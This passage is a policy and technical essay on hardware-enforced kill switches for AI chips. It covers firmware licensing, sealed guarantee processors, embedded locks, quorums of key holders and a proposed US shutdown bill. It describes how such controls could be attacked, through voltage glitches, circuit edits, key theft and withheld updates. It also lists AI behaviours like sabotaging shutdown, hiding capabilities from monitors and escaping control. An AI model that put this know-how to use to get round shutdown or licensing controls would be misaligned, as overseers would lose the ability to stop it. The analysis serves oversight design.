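Someone with physical access to the chip could also attack the firmware signature check itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes disturbing the voltage at the moment of the check so that the chip accepts altered firmware. Buhren and Krachenfels used the same kind of attack on AMD's Secure Processor. Petrie concedes that firmware licensing is open to physical attacks but expects them to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, although a host with a stolen model might need to attack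 only eight.

Existing chips are another difficulty because their owners have to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Neither would work on a smuggler who already has the chips and never contacts the manufacturer.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The second design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), places a small guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything outside it, and seals both in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The guarantee processor can see the data and instructions sent to the chip and can block them.

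A firmware licence applies to everything the chip does, so signers who want to stop one dangerous model have to stop every other model on that chip too. A guarantee processor could be more selective. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size. The processor could also block the chip if its owner fails to install updates regularly, such as every three months.

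A hidden flaw in the guarantee processor would undermine all of this. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, as in a 2-of-3 quorum, so that one compromised processor can neither unlock nor block the AI chip.

#### Building the enclosure

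A typical enclosure has a fine mesh of wires in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. If battery-powered sensors detect the change, the device erases its secret keys. The device could also destroy the AI chip, for example with a high-voltage surge, so that the attacker can't use the chip without the guarantee processor.

A device that can destroy an expensive chip is an attractive target for saboteurs. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. False alarms remain a risk, and a destroyed chip, unlike one with an expired licence, can't return to service.

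The enclosure also has to let heat out, since a single Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Air or liquid has to pass through without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. An enclosure around a whole server or rack would be easier to design, but one failed part could then make repairs necessary, and ideally the enclosure is never opened. Designers could include spare chips instead of relying on repairs.

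Companies already sell sealed cryptographic devices with the highest rating under the US standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current ones, though someone broke an older IBM model. But these devices produce far less heat than an AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

#### Adding it to existing machines

A guarantee processor could replace an existing component, such as the network card that connects a server's AI chips to the rest of a data centre. Petrie and Aarne favour this option because other companies could build the card without much help from the chip's manufacturer. It would work well for limiting large training runs, which send huge amounts of data between servers. It seems less effective for controlling a single copied model, because a model that fits in one server may need the network card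 only for short questions and answers, and the host could perhaps send those another way.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports the idea of flexHEGs but describes them as conceptual, and it recommends developing offline licensing at the same time instead of waiting for them.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches are thousands of small security blocks spread across the AI chip, rather than a single guarded processor. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right, and stops performing it when its licence runs out.

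The circuit that checks an ECDSA signature takes up most of the block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The total for 10,000 blocks is

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The circuit that generates random numbers for the nonces is tiny by comparison, and one published version uses only 70 transistors. The locks are therefore cheap in space, though placing thousands of them would complicate the chip's layout.

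A footnote in Petrie's paper gives the number of licences in his five-year example as about 36 trillion, but its factors multiply to 3.65 trillion. Even with the larger number, a new 128-bit nonce has only about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching an earlier one, so the error doesn't matter.

The manufacturer builds the signers' public key permanently into the circuit, so a host cannot substitute its own key. An attacker who scans the chip finds no secret to steal. But if a thief obtains enough signing keys or key shares to issue licences, the thief can unlock every chip with that public key for the rest of the chip's life.

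### What manufacturers would have to do

Petrie wrote or co-wrote the main papers on all three designs, and the time estimates below come mostly from him and Aarne. No manufacturer has confirmed these estimates.

| Design | Help needed from the chip's manufacturer | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Write, sign and distribute new firmware | Three months for a proof of concept; about a year to deploy |
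| Guarantee processor added to existing machines | Less, especially if it replaces the network card | Goal of large-scale use by 2027 |
| Guarantee processor built into new chips | Change the chip or its circuit board | One to four years to reach all leading designs |
| Embedded security blocks | Place the blocks throughout the chip and let outsiders inspect the design | Two to four years, going by Petrie's 2024 estimate for licensing in hardware |

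Petrie and Aarne estimate that after a new generation of chips launches, the previous one remains useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They therefore expect a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in guarantee processors. If manufacturers had started when the paper appeared in April 2025, that period would end between late 2028 and early 2033.

Even this is too optimistic for a switch meant to stop a copied model. A chip too slow to train the next advanced model can still run an existing one, so unlocked chips would remain a problem for as long as they worked. Encrypting the model and adding a gate requires no new AI chips, which is a good reason to do that first.

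### The signing load

Each security block needs its own licence, and Petrie's paper doesn't explain how the signers could produce so many. His example has 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 licences a second.

With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the figure would be about 230,000 licences a second. No group of people can approve licences that fast. If each check took ten seconds, a signer would need about 230,000 staff working day and night to handle the smaller number.

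So a computer would have to sign for each member of the quorum. Sharing one automated service would expose the whole quorum to a theft like the one at Binance. Under a 3-of-5 rule, each signer should run a separate machine, so that an attacker who takes over one machine controls only one of the five signatures. Each machine should accept only the chips on a list approved by the signer's staff. The list should expire every day, so that the machine stops signing if the staff do nothing.

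#### Signing licences in batches

The signers could greatly reduce the load by batching many nonces in a hash tree, as in a licence log, and signing only the value at the top. Petrie's design would then need an extra circuit in each block to check that the tree contains the block's nonce.

One tree for each chip would cut the load from 23,000 signatures a second to 23. One tree for all million chips would need only two signatures a day from each signer, though each block would have to check 30 hashes (960 bytes). Three signers could approve each batch in person at a ceremony. But every owner would have to submit its nonces on time, and a chip that missed the deadline or restarted afterwards would have to wait for the next batch. A tree for each data centre seems more practical. With 1,000 data centres, each signer would produce 2,000 signatures a day, which a machine could handle easily.

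The signers should ask for the full list of nonces and build the tree themselves, because an owner who sent only the top value could hide nonces from smuggled chips among those from its registered chips. With the full list, the signers can check that an owner with 1,000 chips has submitted no more than a million nonces. But the list doesn't show which chips the nonces came from, so an owner could still leave a registered chip idle and submit a smuggled chip's nonces in its place.

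Petrie estimates that sending the list would require about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data for each chip. He warns that this may worry owners of data centres with no internet connection, since someone could use the same channel to smuggle out secrets.

#### Short-lived delegation

The quorum could instead authorise an automated signer for a short time. For example, three people could sign a certificate at noon each day that lets one key issue licences for 10,000 named chips over the next 24 hours. If each licence lasted 12 hours, a thief who stole the key immediately could keep the chips running for at most 36 hours, because the last licence could start just before the certificate expired. This limit assumes that the chips don't let their owners stockpile licences.

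Delegation works only if the chip can check whether the certificate has expired. A guarantee processor could do this, because Petrie and Aarne's design includes a reliable clock. Petrie's security blocks only count operations, so they can't detect that a certificate has expired. A host with a stolen key could keep using it with the old certificate forever. A version number wouldn't solve this, since the host could withhold newer certificates from the blocks. Batching is much safer for embedded locks because the quorum itself signs every batch of fresh nonces.

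### Does redundancy force an attacker to defeat every lock?

Defenders of computer systems usually must stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one success. Petrie argues that embedded locks reverse this, because the attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. Elsewhere in the paper, he says the attacker must disable "the majority" of the blocks. The difference matters because defeating some of the locks may yield a slower but working chip if software can avoid the parts that have halted. Petrie recommends auditing the layout to ensure that several blocks control every path.

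Redundancy helps most against attacks that an attacker must repeat for each block. Suppose that a voltage glitch makes one block accept a false licence once in every 100 attempts (an illustrative rate), and that each attempt takes a second. Unlocking 1,000 blocks one at a time would take about 28 hours. If each false licence allowed half a day of use, the attacker would spend more time unlocking the chip than using it. With 10,000 blocks, the attack would take more than 11 days. An attack that affected many blocks at once would be much faster, so Petrie suggests that each block run its checks at random times.

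The table lists the main attacks he considers and the defences he proposes. The last column is an assessment of whether adding more copies of the same block would make the attack harder.

| Attack | Proposed defence | Do more copies help? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage or laser glitches | Random timing; detectors that reset the allowance | Yes |
| Editing the chip's circuits | Put the lock's transistors next to the logic they control | Yes |
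| Running programs only on unlocked paths | Audit the layout | Only if they cover the missing paths |
| Reusing a licence | Random nonces or a permanent counter | Not if the same fault makes all the nonces predictable |
| Extracting secrets from the chip | Store only public keys, or different secrets in each block | Yes, if the secrets differ |
| Backdoor added during design or manufacture | Audit the design; take apart a sample of chips | Not if the backdoor affects every block |
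| Breaking the signature method | Mix several methods, some resistant to quantum computers | No |
| Stealing the signers' keys | A quorum, HSMs, and different keys for different batches of chips | No |

Redundancy gives no protection against a design flaw that every block shares. If the blocks all mistakenly accept a signature made up of zeros, the attacker can send that signature to all 10,000.

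Petrie's remedy is to put several different kinds of block on each chip. One kind could replace random nonces with a permanent counter, which would need about 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Another could use secret keys shared with the signers instead of public-key signatures. A third could avoid cryptography by storing 10,000 secret bits and requiring a different selection of 50 each time. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an attacker would still need about a year of guessing to forge a licence for this third kind.

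Using different designs makes the chip harder for attackers to unlock but more likely to lock by mistake. Suppose a chip needs four kinds of block to work, and each kind has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that lets attackers in. The chance that all four have such a flaw is one in 100 million. But if each kind also has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that wrongly locks the chip, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 3.9%, almost four times the risk with a single design. A manufacturer can't repair such a flaw in a chip it has already sold.

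Redundancy doesn't help against someone who holds valid licence keys, because every block will accept their licences. Blocks that use shared secrets could make theft easier, because the signers would need a copy of every block's key. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the 256-bit keys would fill only 32 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick. The signers could split each key with Shamir's method, but they would then have to combine shares or compute jointly for every licence.

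Different signers could also control the keys for different kinds of block. If each of five signers controlled the keys for one fifth of the blocks, a thief would have to steal keys from all five to use the whole chip. But this would permanently fix a 5-of-5 rule in the hardware, so one signer who refused or lost a key could stop every chip.

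## Who should hold the keys, and under what authority

A 3-of-5 rule sets how many signers must agree, but how the switch works in practice depends just as much on who the five signers are and on the law or contract that entitles them to refuse.

### Possible groups of signers

The table covers an AI that needs an expiring licence, so signers stop it by refusing to sign and block a stop by continuing to sign. It excludes the host's ability to switch off its own machines. The thresholds are illustrative.

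| Signers | Licence rule | Who can stop the AI | Who can block a stop | Who could use the switch for coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 1-of-1 | The government alone | The government alone | The government |
| Five agencies of one government | 3-of-5 | Any three agencies | Any three agencies | A leader who controls three agencies |
| Developer, regulator and host | 2-of-3 | Any two | Any two, such as the developer and host | The regulator, with one partner |
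| Five states, majority rule | 3-of-5 | Any three states | Any three states | Three allied states |
| Five states, any one sufficient | 1-of-5 | Only all five together | Any one state | Only all five together |

A single government holding all the keys can act quickly, but it could also threaten to shut down a foreign hospital's AI to win a trade dispute. If that government runs the dangerous model itself, nobody else can shut the model down. Dividing the keys among its agencies protects against a rogue official or a stolen key, but less well against a leader who can dismiss every agency head. A court would be harder for that leader to control, but courts rarely rule within a day.

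The developer, the regulator and the host know the most about a commercial model. But under a 2-of-3 rule, the developer and host can outvote the regulator, and both earn money while the model runs. The host can already stop the model by cutting the power, so it doesn't need a key. It would be better to give keys only to the regulator and the developer and require both signatures for the model to run, so that either can stop it by refusing to sign. The regulator's signature could require approval from several officials, to make abuse harder.

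If five states hold the keys and a majority can disable chips, three allies can cut off the other two. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests letting a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to withhold their licences to disable it. This protects well against coercion but works poorly as an emergency switch, because any one of the five could keep a dangerous system running, including its own.

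### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give the decision to one government department. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. The details below come from the text on Lieu's website.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, could order a company to stop its AI system, cut off users or take some other proportionate step. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them could veto the order, so this is effectively a 1-of-1 rule.

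The bill covers companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, if they meet two conditions. The computing power used to develop the system must cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The department would update these definitions every year. Four kinds of incident would justify an order:

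- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly.

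A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. But the bill sets no time limit on an order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

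The bill would require companies to have "a technical capability" to stop their systems, and software similar to OpenAI's Control Room might be enough. It doesn't require special hardware or approval by several parties. Because the duty falls on the company, the bill would do little about a stolen model running on a hidden host's machines.

A multi-signature switch could still operate alongside such a law, with two restrictions. The company would have to preserve the model's weights after an order, so the signers couldn't respond by destroying their key shares. The company would also need its own way to stop the model, or a quorum that kept issuing licences could prevent the company from obeying the order.

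#### The bill's prospects

On November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. It had at least 11 cosponsors by early October, including two Republicans, according to PolicyRisk. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January, when Lieu will be part of the House leadership. Even so, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which AI proposals could become law.

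A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, is closer to passing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* (Eastland, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act would help the government find smuggled chips but not disable them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting. His bill would be much closer to a hardware kill switch than H.R. 9917.

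### Rules that the signers can change

FlexHEGs, sealed guarantee processors that sit beside AI chips, would enforce whatever rules their signers most recently approved. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed that several parties sign each update. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such hardware, Dalrymple (2025) adds three ideas about how the rules should change.

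#### Updates every ten minutes

Dalrymple wants signers to be able to change the rules perhaps every ten minutes, so they can respond to an AI emergency. Chips could receive the updates over a one-way link, which would let a data centre stay otherwise disconnected from the internet.

Thieves with enough keys could act just as quickly. A hostile host could also block an update and keep using the old rules until they expired, which could take three months in Aarne and Petrie's example. Rules that expired after ten minutes would prevent this but, like ten-minute licences, would stop everyone's lawful work during a brief outage.

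#### A quorum that can change the quorum

One state could start the scheme alone and admit others later without making new chips. For example, the United States might begin with the only key and move to a 3-of-5 rule once four other states had joined. This makes the scheme easier to start, but the other states would be buying chips with only a promise that the founder would share control, which it might never do. In any quorum, changing the members should take more signatures than changing an ordinary rule.

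#### Limits that nobody can undo

Dalrymple also wants signers to be able to give up some of their powers permanently. They could promise never to restrict medical imaging, for example, and neither their successors nor anyone who stole their keys could break the promise. But if someone later disguised a dangerous model as medical imaging, the signers couldn't close the loophole.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that such limits are easy to write, because a chip can't readily determine whether a new rule unfairly disadvantages one state. They discuss two simpler versions. One is a ratchet, which allows the rules only to become more permissive. The other is a baseline that always allows small computations, which they compare to a bill of rights. They warn that better algorithms could eventually make computations below a fixed size limit dangerous.

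#### When the signers disagree

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign a change to the rules. This prevents a majority from targeting one state, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be. If the approvers can't agree before the current rules expire, all the chips lock. To avoid this, the design could let a majority, or even a single approver, extend the existing rules.

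If one signature is enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needs a majority of three blocs, two of them could make demands of the third by threatening to withhold their signatures and let everyone's chips lock.

### Objections to built-in switches

#### A single point of attack

In the summer of 2025, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers". Nvidia's GPUs are in MRI machines and air-traffic radar systems, so a flaw in the switch could endanger lives. The company compares such a switch to the Clipper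 Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read people's messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and it damaged users' trust.

Much of this argument concerns a secret control held by one party. Supporters of flexHEGs instead propose published rules and several signers. Aarne and Petrie would put the locks only on specialised AI chips. They also suggest that rival blocs each supply a guarantee processor and that the device lock if the two disagree, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to escape the rules.

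These are good answers to the danger of a stolen key or a hidden backdoor, but not to that of an ordinary bug. A bug in a lock shared by every chip could disable millions of chips, no matter how many signers there are. Requiring two processors to agree would add to this risk. Nvidia's objection is therefore strongest against locks in all chips and much weaker against a gate for one model.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing restrictions, but its position on tracking has softened. It now plans to require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Reporting a chip's location doesn't disable it, so the plan doesn't reverse Nvidia's opposition to kill switches.

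#### Owners' control of their machines

Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Dalrymple replies that the authorities should control only which computations can run. The owner should be able to trust that the hardware will never leak data or alter results, even after future updates, and that nobody has a secret way to shut it down.

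This would reassure an owner who fears spying, but the dealer's disclosure will hardly satisfy an owner who objects to the brake itself. A gate takes away much less control because it restricts only one encrypted model. An owner who rejects the signers' terms can still use the same chips for anything else.

#### States that fear a foreign switch

A state may refuse to buy chips that a rival can disable. The protections Aarne and Petrie suggest include a veto over new rules, an international design process and licences that any one of several states can issue. They warn that these protections would backfire if a state secretly found a way to unlock its own chips and then used its veto to keep everyone else's locked.

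They use a simple model to estimate when a state would break an agreement. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, with the agreement itself worth 1. Let d be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to defect wins if it doesn't. Losing counts as zero, as does catastrophe. Defection pays if

W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state would need a chance of winning above 74% to gain by defecting. If a secret way around the locks raised p to 90%, the left side would be 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2, and the state would gain by defecting. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that locks the chips, since the other states could respond as soon as they detected cheating. The model is crude, but this seems a good reason not to make a hardware kill switch the main part of a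 treaty between rivals.

### Fast pauses and slow restarts

If an emergency stop needs broad agreement, it may come too late, but if one or two people can order it, they can also abuse it. One compromise is to let a few signers pause the model briefly and require many to decide what happens next. The following rule for nine signers is an illustration, not a published proposal:

- Any two signers can pause the model for 24 hours.
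- Seven signers can end the pause early.
- After 24 hours, the model restarts only if five signers approve a new licence. Five refusals therefore prolong the pause.

With nine signers and a majority rule, either restarting the model or prolonging the pause takes five votes. A signer who doesn't respond counts as refusing the restart, so the model stays off if too few people answer. If either decision required seven votes, a split of six for restarting and three against would settle nothing, and the model would still have to be either on or off.

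Two dishonest signers could pause the model again as soon as it restarted. To prevent this, the gate could bar anyone who had joined a pause from joining another for 30 days, which would limit the time lost to about one day a month. The rule would also bar honest signers who had raised a false alarm. If they then saw a real danger, they would have to wait unless two other signers shared their concern and paused the model.

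The pause order also has to reach the gate, and a hostile host can discard it. The gate could instead require automatic approvals every hour from eight of the nine signers and stop without them. Any two signers could then pause it by withholding approval. But if each signer's system were independently offline 1% of the time, at least two would be offline at once for about 30 hours a year, and each occasion could trigger a day-long pause. For most services, the one-day licence is a better backstop against a hostile host.

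Even a short pause could be dangerous if a hospital or power grid depends on the model. Under H.R. 9917, the department is to consider moving such services to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Signers could prepare by keeping a licence for the earlier version valid at all times.

Congress could also apply the asymmetric rule to H.R. 9917. The Secretary, acting alone, could still order an immediate shutdown, but the order would lapse after a few days unless a court or a panel of several agencies confirmed it.
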